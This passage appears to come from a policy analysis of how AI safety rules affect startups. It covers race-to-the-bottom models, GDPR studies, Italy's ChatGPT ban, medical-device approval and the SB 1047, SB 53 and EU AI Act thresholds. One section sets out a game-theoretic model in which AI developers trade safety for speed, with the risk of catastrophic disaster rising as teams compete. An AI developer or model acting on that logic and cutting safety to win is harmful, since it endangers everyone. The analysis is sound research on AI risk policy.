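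Andreessen suspects the Baptists too. He says that people with jobs in AI safety or AI ethics "are paid to be doomers", and that anyone with a salary or grant for spreading alarm is probably a bootlegger. Alan Jacobs, in critical notes on the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave for this and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern. Andreessen concedes that attacking motives isn't enough, and then argues that AI has no goals of its own and so could never decide to kill anyone. If he is right, rules meant to prevent that would impose burdens and bring hardly any benefits. But the bootlegger theory can't show that he is right, because bootleggers can profit from a necessary rule as easily as from a pointless one.

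A 2026 newsletter piece in Dossier makes much the same argument, but its author thinks most "AI Doomers" are sincere, so the piece mainly criticizes the effects their rules would have.

### Trust, innovation and shared reputation

Rules and voluntary caution can also bring a company customers. The economist George Akerlof explained one way in 1970, using the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on the market gets worse and buyers offer even less.

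The same thing could happen with AI products. In another invented example, half the AI tools on sale to hospitals are carefully made. A careful tool is worth $100,000 to a hospital and costs $70,000 to make. A careless one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000, so a careful company loses $10,000 on every sale. Once the careful companies leave the market, the hospital pays no more than $20,000 and gets a careless tool.

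Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can sustain a market in which buyers can't judge quality for themselves. A large company already has a brand name and a startup doesn't, so an independent certificate may be worth more to the startup, even though both pay the same for it.

But the certificate has to measure something. Askell and colleagues compare advanced AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers can't judge, and warn that developers and regulators may not be able to judge an AI system's safety very well either. They also point out that buyers care mainly about harm to themselves. If a car's brakes fail, pedestrians can get hurt as well as the owner, who may not have paid extra to protect pedestrians.

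Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict but well-designed environmental rules can push firms into innovations that save at least as much as the rules cost. A company that has to cut its waste, for instance, may discover that it was throwing away useful material. An AI startup that has to record what its system does might find faults sooner and spend less on repairs.

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same journal that a firm interested in profit should have made such savings already. If it hadn't, the savings most likely weren't worth the trouble, and a rule that forces the change will usually lower profits. Defenders of Porter can answer that managers overlook things, which is plausible at a ten-person company where nobody has time to review procedures. But such a company also has the least time to spend on a rule that turns out to save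 nothing. The thesis is best read as describing what sometimes happens, and it would be unwise to count on it when setting a compliance cost.

Companies in a young industry also share a reputation. If one firm's medical chatbot kills a patient, hospitals may stop buying from all of them, and legislators may write harsher rules for everyone. Each firm therefore has a good reason to want the others to be careful, but a small firm has less reason to be careful itself, because most of the damage to the industry's reputation falls on other companies. A startup's losses are also limited to what it owns. If it has $2 million and causes $200 million of harm, its victims can't recover the other $198 million from it.

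### The race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can make every developer less careful than it would like to be. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

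The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

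A team that trims its safety a little gains a slightly better chance of winning, and accepts a slightly higher chance of disaster if it would have won anyway. In the simplest case, where nobody knows anyone's capability, the two effects balance when each of the n teams chooses

safety = µ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, each team chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose complete safety and the risk vanishes. It also vanishes if µ doubles, because skill then matters so much more than recklessness that cutting corners isn't worth it.

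In the two-team race, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, or if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader has more reason to hurry when it sees a rival close behind.

By the same formula, if one of the two teams raises its safety from 0.5 to 1 and the other stays at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning drops from one in two to one in eight. The chance of disaster falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent. If both teams move to 1, each still wins half the time, because subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change who is ahead. The risk of disaster falls to zero, and each team's expected payoff doubles.

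Armstrong and colleagues don't include a regulator in their model, though they mention agreements that would let teams escape the race. A law requiring the same level of safety from every team would have the same effect. A September 2026 opinion piece in Financial Express similarly argued that safety stops being a competitive disadvantage once the same rules bind every frontier developer.

A size threshold can undo the common rule if an exempt team is strong enough to win. Suppose that in the two-team race, the law requires complete safety from one team and exempts the other. The exempt team does best by cutting its safety to about 0.8, and it then wins two races out of three. Exempting a maker of legal software doesn't undo the rule, because that company isn't trying to build the first powerful AI. The difficult case is a new frontier lab with little revenue but a lot of computing power,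 which is one reason to define a threshold by computing power as well as revenue.

In most versions of the model, each extra team also makes disaster more likely, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Critics of safety advocacy fear that kind of concentration. If the model is right, a new frontier competitor adds danger as well as lowering prices, so a policy that protects such competitors carries a risk.

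How much to trust the model depends on whether AI development has a finish line. Askell and colleagues think it may be an endless contest to stay ahead, in which losing one round isn't final. They also argue that drug companies, which have good reason to hurry, don't race to the bottom on safety because law, liability and customers have made carelessness expensive for them.

### Getting rivals to be careful together

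Askell and colleagues use a table of payoffs to describe two companies that each choose whether to be careful. In an example with invented numbers, each company gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its careless rival gets 12. Each company does better by being careless whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 10.

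Now suppose that fines or lawsuits take 3 from any careless firm. Against a careful rival, carelessness brings 9, which is worse than 10. Against a careless rival it brings 1, which is still better than 0. A firm should therefore be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. In general, if p is the chance that the rival is careful, caution is the better choice when

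p × (both careful) + (1 − p) × (careful alone) > p × (careless alone) + (1 − p) × (both careless),

where each bracketed outcome stands for what the firm itself receives. If the penalty rises to 5, caution is best even against a careless rival.

Companies or governments can try to change each term in the formula. They can build trust that others will keep their word, increase the reward when everyone is careful, or make it less ruinous to be the only careful firm. They can also reduce the gain from cheating and make a general failure more damaging.

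Industries have tried to do this themselves. American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and chemical companies created Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish offenders. A promise among AI companies would probably need similar backing, especially if new firms could enter the market without making it.

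### When it is worth waiting

A race can make companies less careful than they would like. Even without a race, they may adopt a technology faster than is good for everyone else. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may prove disastrous at an unknown date, and if it does, some of the sectors that switched won't be able to go back.

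Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so waiting provides information about the risk. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is in the near future, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how much it would then lose. Sectors with little potential for harm should switch first.

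Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and a 50 per cent chance that a sector can't switch back. They set the damage at one to five times the sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Adoption is slower in the second case because, in their model, a more powerful technology also does more damage, and faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that the loss from a short delay is relatively small. When the possible damage is small, faster growth speeds adoption up.

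In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to tax each sector's use of the technology. Another is what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors adopt it freely but makes high-risk sectors wait. Under such a policy, a startup that writes advertisements could launch at once, while one that runs power stations might run out of money before it was allowed to launch.

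The results depend on strong assumptions, and the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. The model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, trying it early in a few sectors might be better. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can become the right choice if rules can prevent misuse. Because each sector has only one representative firm, the model can't show whether waiting would help incumbents or newcomers.

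### A startup and an incumbent under the same rule

The last example, also invented, combines several of these effects. A startup has ten employees, spends $200,000 a month and has $2.4 million in the bank. Its product will be ready in six months and will then bring in $300,000 a month. An incumbent with $2 billion in cash plans to launch a rival product on the same day and expects it to bring in $3 million a month. With no rule, the startup would have $1.8 million at the end of the year.

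First, suppose a new law makes both companies pay $600,000 for testing and wait an extra six months. After paying for the test, the startup has enough money for nine months, but it can't launch until month twelve, so it closes unless investors put in another $600,000. The incumbent loses more, $18.6 million in fees and missed sales, but this is less than 1 per cent of its cash.

Next, suppose the law has a size threshold that exempts the startup. The startup launches after six months and has the market to itself for another six, so the law helps it. But if the startup's product depends on a new model that it rents from the incumbent, and the law delays that model, the startup has to wait too and has no money left by the time it launches.

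Finally, suppose the exemption remains but the customers are hospitals that buy only independently tested products. The law doesn't require the startup to take the test, but if it skips the test, it will sell nothing and run out of money at the end of the year. If it takes the test, it needs the same extra $600,000 as in the first case. Once it launches, it makes $100,000 a month, enough to repay that money in six months before interest. The test costs the same as it did under the uniform law, but now it brings in customers the startup couldn't otherwise have had.

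For caution to pay, two conditions must hold. The first is that

extra sales + avoided losses > testing costs + sales lost to delay + sales lost to less careful rivals.

Only the company's own losses count here, so a precaution can be worth taking for society and still be unprofitable for the company. A rule that applies to all companies reduces the last item on the right, and customers who value testing increase the first item on the left.

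The second condition is that the company has enough cash to pay for the test and all its salaries until launch. The startup in the example has $2.4 million and needs $3 million, so it fails this condition even when the first one holds. It would meet the condition if the test cost $60,000 and took one month, because it would then launch in month seven with $940,000 left.

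## Natural experiments: what earlier precautionary rules did to young firms

The startup in the last example was invented. To learn how rules affect real startups, researchers need a rule that applied to some firms but not others for reasons unrelated to the firms' performance. Economists call this a natural experiment. Governments sometimes create one by accident, when a law takes effect in Europe but not in America, or when Italy blocks a product but France does not.

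Researchers usually analyse natural experiments with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under the rule. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a worldwide boom. Suppose European startups closed 100 funding deals a month before a new law and 100 a month after it, while American startups went from 100 to 120. If European deals would otherwise have grown as American ones did, the law reduced them by 20 a month.

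The estimate is reliable only if the affected group and the comparison group were following similar trends before the law took effect. Researchers check this by looking at earlier months, or by assigning the law a false start date and seeing whether an effect still appears. The law must also leave the comparison group unaffected. If it led investors to move ten deals a month from Europe to America, Europe would lose ten deals, but the estimated loss would be twenty because America also gained ten.

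### Europe's data protection law

Researchers have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more than any other case. The EU adopted it in 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, app developers, for example, had to ask customers' permission before using their data to target advertisements and let them see, correct and erase that data. Companies that broke the law risked fines of up to 4 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

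The law had no size threshold. Diego Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, says in slides that the law affected more than 20 million firms. He cites industry estimates that compliance cost about €1.7 million for a small or medium-sized firm and over €70 million for a large one. The large firm paid about 40 times as much but may easily have had several hundred times the revenue.

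In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) looked at whether investors put less money into European startups after GDPR. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, they used the Crunchbase and VentureXpert databases to compare deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. A Data Catalyst Institute press release reports the results as 26.1 per cent fewer EU deals a month and 33.8 per cent less money per deal. Together, those figures would mean that total investment was about half what it would have been without GDPR.

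In the journal version of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman report that the fall in investment was steepest for newer ventures, for those that worked with data and for those that sold to consumers. The fall was much smaller in the two years between the law's adoption and its enforcement. Investors therefore seem to have reacted more to the duties themselves than to the news that they were coming.

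People who quote this research often report a relative fall as an absolute one. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reports that investment in EU startups "has fallen by 36%", then explains that it was flat in the EU while it rose by 50 per cent in the United States and other places. On these figures, EU startups raised about a third less than they would have if investment had kept pace, but no less than before. ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank, announced a drop of more than 50 per cent in the money invested, while the same early draft had found 18 per cent fewer deals.

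The same gap could also have appeared if American venture capital boomed in 2018 for unrelated reasons. Some of the missing European money may have gone to American startups, which would exaggerate the effect. But many American startups serve Europeans and had to obey the GDPR too, which would make the estimate too low. Data Catalyst helped to fund Wagman's work as well as publicising it, and conceded in its press release that the long-run effect is unclear.

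A later study suggests that young companies lost some guidance as well as money. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that established American investors became less likely to lead a European funding round or to fund one alone. The lead investor usually examines the startup and sets the terms, and others follow, so a founder who loses one may lose the rest of the round.

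The most dramatic result comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), who followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They concluded that the GDPR made about a third of the available apps disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduces both app use and the value people get from apps by about a third in the long run. That estimate of value leaves out any gains in privacy, and the remaining apps did become less intrusive.

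Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control condition and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated the exits. If Google had cleared out neglected apps in the same months, those removals would have looked like an effect of the GDPR, because the study had no comparison group of apps that the law didn't affect. The fall in new apps is more relevant to startups than the exits, since many of the apps that vanished may have been abandoned projects. But that finding also comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the number of new apps could have fallen because the store was already crowded.

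There is better evidence that the law favoured large suppliers. Websites buy services such as advertising and visitor statistics from specialist companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which of these suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase was among suppliers that handle personal data, as we would expect if the GDPR was the cause. Website owners who worry about fines may trust a famous supplier more, even if a small one has complied just as well. However, we can learn little from one week's figures about whether small suppliers won their customers back.

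The costs look far smaller in a study of ordinary firms. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues compared EU firms with similar American ones and found that the EU firms cut the data they stored by 26 per cent and the data they processed by 15 per cent. They calculate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22 per cent rise in the price of data. Because most firms spend little of their budget on data, this raised total production costs by 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

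That is hard to reconcile with a bill of €1.7 million, which would be 0.6 per cent of costs only for a firm spending about €280 million a year. No ordinary startup spends that much. The discrepancy probably arises partly because Demirer and colleagues infer the cost from how firms changed their use of data and computing. If a firm hired a privacy lawyer without changing how it used either, the lawyer's fees would barely affect the estimate, yet fixed costs of this sort are hardest on small companies. An average over ordinary firms is also a poor guide to the costs of a startup whose whole product is data.

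Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* describes another study, which covered 61 countries. Among firms that depended heavily on EU markets, profits fell by an average of 8 per cent and sales by 2 per cent after the GDPR took effect. Small technology firms did worse, while big providers of IT services had no significant decline. Brookings warns that cause and effect are hard to establish because rules seldom change in isolation.

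These studies make it likely that the GDPR hurt young data companies more than old ones, at least for a year or so. Critics of AI safety rules can fairly cite them against any law that applies to small firms. They are much weaker evidence against a law like SB 53, because it exempts small companies, while a startup had to obey the GDPR from its first European customer. The GDPR also restricted targeted advertising, which was how many apps made money. Having to test a model for dangerous abilities takes time and money, but it doesn't usually take away a startup's source of income.

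### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had paused the service because a fault let some users see other people's chat histories. OpenAI restored access in Italy on 28 April after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The Italian block is the closest thing on record to a precautionary halt of a popular AI product. It is a good natural experiment because it came without warning and for reasons unrelated to the Italian economy.

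The first estimate appeared while the ban was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using data on more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing website GitHub. They reported that Italian output, measured by releases of finished versions of programs, fell by about 50 per cent for two working days and then recovered. Only 2.4 per cent of the programmers released something on an average day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

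A year later the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. This time they found no significant effect on overall output, though Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their code. Less experienced programmers, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did more. They were about 10 per cent more likely than usual to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes.

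One possible reason is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were less able to spot. The ban was also easy to get round. Searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, jumped in Italy, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used a longer window and got a different result. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered Italians' productivity by 6.4 per cent and their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Beginners lost the most productivity, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that they gained. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge work that people plan, write, test and revise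 over weeks. Their argument is good, and a loss of about 6 per cent seems a better guide to a month-long ban than the estimates of 50 per cent or zero. Still, all three studies count public activity on GitHub, much of it by volunteers, and nobody knows how much of it came from startups.

Share prices are a more direct measure of how companies fared. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) paired 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, shares in Italian firms in the industries that stood to gain most from ChatGPT, such as information and professional services, did 8.7 per cent worse than those of their counterparts. Shares in younger Italian firms did 6.8 per cent worse than those in older ones, and shares in small firms did 7.1 per cent worse than those in large ones. Bertomeu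 and colleagues think the ban protected established firms, because ChatGPT had been helping small ones catch up.

The researchers checked whether these companies were more sensitive to bad news about Italy in general. When the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022, the exposed firms did not fall behind, so that explanation looks unlikely. But 8.7 per cent of a company's value is a very large loss for four weeks without a chatbot, especially when many people expected it to come back. The exposed firms' shares also showed no notable recovery in the two months after it returned. Investors may have been pricing in the chance of stricter AI rules, in which case the figure reflects fear of regulation as well as the loss of the tool.

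"Small" and "young" are relative terms here too, since every firm in the sample was publicly traded and the median firm was worth €315 million. A ten-person startup might have suffered more because it relied on free tools, or less because its staff were free to use a virtual private network, which a large company's security rules might forbid.

The headline of a university news article about the research, Savat (2023), *A cautionary tale*, says that the ban hurt Italy's economy. The working paper found no significant fall in the Italian market as a whole, perhaps because gains for some firms offset losses for others. The peer-reviewed version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, focuses on financial analysts and found that those based in Italy published fewer and less accurate profit forecasts during the ban. Its abstract no longer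 includes the fall in exposed firms' share prices, so the 8.7 per cent figure is best treated as provisional.

The Italian case is relevant to measures that remove a product people already use, such as the American directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to block access to two of its models. A pause in training new models would instead let startups keep the models they already rent. They would lose only the improvements they expected, and the Italian studies can't show how much those are worth.

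### Waiting for approval

When Sacks warns of an "FDA for AI", he means the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve high-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them. The economist Ariel Stern studied about 30 years of its decisions on devices such as heart valves and stents, the small tubes that keep arteries open. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) reports that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in approval than the devices that followed it. She estimates that the delay costs at least 7 per cent of the cost of bringing such a device to market.

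The hypothetical startup in the earlier example spends $200,000 a month, so a 7.2-month delay would cost it about $1.4 million before it sold anything. Firms short of money do seem to avoid going first. Their share among pioneers was 25 to 52 per cent lower than among followers, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The delay may not be the reason, since inventing a new kind of device is expensive even without regulation, and these firms might have left it to others anyway.

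Stern's most useful finding for AI is that the delay arose because neither the company nor the agency knew what evidence would be enough. Devices that were technically more novel did not take much longer. After the agency published guidelines for nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months. An AI testing law might therefore do much less harm to startups if the government published the tests before requiring anyone to pass them. Writing those tests would be harder for AI than for stents, because people still disagree about how to test a model for the dangers that safety advocates worry about most.

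In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied the opposite change, in which the agency relaxed its rules for some established types of device and left others as they were, allowing a difference-in-differences comparison. Where the rules were relaxed, companies produced more and better inventions and new firms entered. Invention increased most among small firms and those with little experience of regulation, which strongly supports the view that approval costs hold such firms back. But the agency chose familiar devices to deregulate, so the result may not extend to a technology whose dangers are still unclear.

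Approval also gives buyers information about how well a product works. Until recently, a company could often sell a stent in the EU after laboratory tests or a small trial, while the American agency demanded a large randomised trial. A post on an LSE blog reports that European doctors had 39 stents to choose from and American doctors had 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe almost a year earlier. But the 81 per cent of European products that never reached America made up only 23 per cent of the stents that European doctors used, so Americans missed less than the product counts suggest. European patients also took more risk, since doctors knew less about how well each stent worked. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found signs that the stricter American tests gave doctors valuable information, though they delayed entry.

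With medical devices, the pioneer waits longest and small firms can follow more quickly. A testing rule for frontier models would probably spread its delays differently, because the first company to submit a new kind of model would usually be a large one such as OpenAI or Anthropic. That company would bear most of the burden of working out the procedure, and a startup that came later with a similar model would benefit. A startup that was first with a new kind of model would be in the position of Stern's pioneers, though it would not have to wait at all if the law exempted it by size.

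### Firms that stay below the line

Exempting small firms has the drawback of giving them a reason to stay small, as French labour law shows. A French company that reaches 50 employees takes on extra duties, including some towards its staff representatives. Hiring the fiftieth person therefore costs much more than that person's salary, and France has noticeably more companies just below 50 employees than just above.

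Economists who matched French company records to patents found that this also affects invention. Firms just below the line were less likely to innovate than their size would predict, and they responded less when demand for their products rose. Growing demand normally gives a firm more reason to invent, because it can sell the result to more people, but a firm with 48 employees may not want to grow. The loss was mainly in small improvements, since growing from 48 employees to 52 may not be worth the extra duties, while growing to 500 is.

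This method can work within a single country. It compares firms just below a rule's threshold with firms a little further from it. The two groups are very similar, except that the first is about to face the rule. The comparison measures the rule's effect near the threshold well, but it doesn't show whether the duties are worthwhile.

For AI, the size of the problem depends on how many companies are near the threshold and how easily they can stay under it. France has many firms with around 50 employees. Very few AI companies have revenue close to SB 53's cutoff of $500 million, and one that does is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety protocol. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be easier to avoid, because a developer decides in advance how much computing power to use. Some might stop just short of it and release a slightly weaker model. That would hold back open-weight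 developers in particular if many of them worked near the limit, and it would create a cluster of models that escape the rules but are almost as capable as the regulated ones.

Lawmakers can soften the jump by adding duties gradually, so that a company just over the threshold has only one or two. They can also raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, though each increase exempts more powerful models.

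### What nobody seems to have measured yet

No comparable study seems to have measured yet how an AI law affects the number of startups founded, where they locate or how much money they raise. Writing about the EU's AI Act mostly concerns expectations. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes a warning from France Digitale, an association of French startups, that the Act could be a heavy financial burden on young companies. It also describes an industry group's concern that investment in European AI would fall, and open letters in which executives said that companies might leave. Some European technology leaders support the Act's approach of matching the rules to the risk. All of these people have an interest in what the law says, and it is much easier for a company to threaten to leave than to do so.

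Measuring the effect will be difficult even after the laws have been in force for some years. A startup in Texas may rent the same model as one in Paris, so a European rule that delays the model affects both, and comparing them would not show the effect. Investment in AI has also grown so quickly, and gone to so few companies, that one very large deal could hide a law's effect on hundreds of small deals. Counting deals and new companies would be more informative than adding up the money.

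None of the rules in these studies was meant to prevent a catastrophe. This has little effect on cost estimates, because a month's delay costs a startup the same whether the regulator is worried about privacy or extinction, but it makes weighing those costs against benefits much harder. Doctors can see within a few years whether a tested stent works better, but a disaster prevented by a safety rule won't appear in any comparison of startups before and after the law.

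If Congress adopts a threshold based on computing power, researchers could compare developers just above it with those just below it. They would first have to check whether developers were keeping just below the threshold, as French firms do by stopping at 49 employees. If so, the two groups would no longer be alike, and the comparison would mostly show which companies had wanted to avoid the law.

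## The legislative record: AI safety bills and what was predicted of them

Even without measurements, anyone can check predictions about AI laws and startups against the legal texts. Some are wrong because the company the critic is worried about doesn't meet the law's definition of a developer. Others depend on how large companies would react, so the texts are less useful for judging them.

Some AI laws apply to developers based on their size, measured by computing power, training cost or revenue. Others apply to particular uses of AI, so even a very small company has duties if it sells software for sorting job applicants. The choice matters a great deal to startups, because ten people can build a hiring tool but can't train a frontier model.

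| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Highest penalty | Small firms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (final text) | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, reasonable care against mass harm, yearly audit | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat violations | No revenue exemption, but the cost floor leaves out cheaper models | Vetoed, September 2024 |
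| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | Below $500 million in revenue, only basic reporting duties and whistleblower rules | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Exempt by revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |
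| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No revenue exemption | Duties began August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Systems for hiring, credit, education and similar uses | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, conformity check | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Simpler paperwork, lower fees, the lower of the two fines | Duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |

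### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, so in this case AI safety advocates did help create the bill that startups complained about.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If a violation led to death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, California's attorney general could have sought a penalty of 10 per cent of the cost of the computing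 used in training, or $10 million for the cheapest covered model.

In June 2024 Y Combinator and more than a hundred startup founders wrote to oppose the bill. They wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI rather than those who build it. They also argued that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, and that the shutdown requirement would in effect ban open-source AI, since developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the thresholds were arbitrary and liable to change, and would therefore burden startups.

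In a *Fortune* essay that August, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would harm universities as well as companies. She expected developers who faced liability for other people's uses of their models to become defensive and share less, which would leave academics and small firms without the open models they depend on. She added that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Li also had her own startup, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz.

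Wiener replied in an open letter on 1 July that nobody would go to jail for a wrong prediction, because perjury means knowingly lying to the government, and that a company that spends less than $100 million on training a model would have no duties under the bill. He had already addressed the objection about downloaded models by narrowing the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controls. In August he dropped the perjury provision and a proposed new regulator, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and Li remained opposed.

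The complaint about shifting thresholds was partly right. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but it couldn't have removed the $100 million floor. As computing got cheaper, fewer models of a given power would have reached that floor, so companies would have fallen outside the bill over time unless they kept spending more. But the floor didn't depend on revenue, so a year-old laboratory with no sales and $2 billion from investors would have had the same duties as Google.

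Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his main reason was almost the reverse of the founders' complaint. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when a smaller, specialised model might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a model was being used for something risky, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He worried about innovation too, but a law written to meet his main objection would cover small models and regulate them by how they are used, so it would reach many more startups than SB 1047.

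Because of the veto, nobody can check the prediction that the bill would cause an exodus from California or a collapse in open-source AI. But under the bill's text, an ordinary application startup would not have had to comply, which rules out the simplest version of the charge.

### Open-weight models and fine-tuning

The most serious objection to SB 1047 was that it could hurt startups that would not have had to comply with it. Many of them build on open-weight models that large developers give away. If a developer faces a lawsuit over what other people do with its model, it may stop giving the model away, and the startups would have to rent a model or use a worse one.

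SB 1047 was vulnerable to this objection. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over the modified copies. This rule protected the startup by leaving responsibility with a company such as Meta, which earned nothing directly from the download and couldn't see what the startup did with the model. Reasonable care isn't a guarantee, and a court might have decided that testing whether safeguards survive cheap fine-tuning was enough, but Meta's lawyers might still have wanted to avoid the legal risk.

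SB 1047 posed less immediate danger than the campaign against it suggested. Meta reported that its largest open model in the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. The bill would not have covered any version of Llama then available, only later, larger ones.

SB 53 creates much less of this problem because its duties are mostly to publish and to report. Under it, Meta could release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking on a new legal duty to prevent misuse by whoever downloads it. The law also defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a startup doesn't become one by lightly fine-tuning someone else's model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification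 takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If it runs at 40 per cent of that speed in practice and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost roughly $14 million. A startup that modified a model of that size would have to spend about a third of that, nearly $5 million, on computing before the European duties applied to it. Most application startups spend far less on fine-tuning, though a few well-funded ones spend more.

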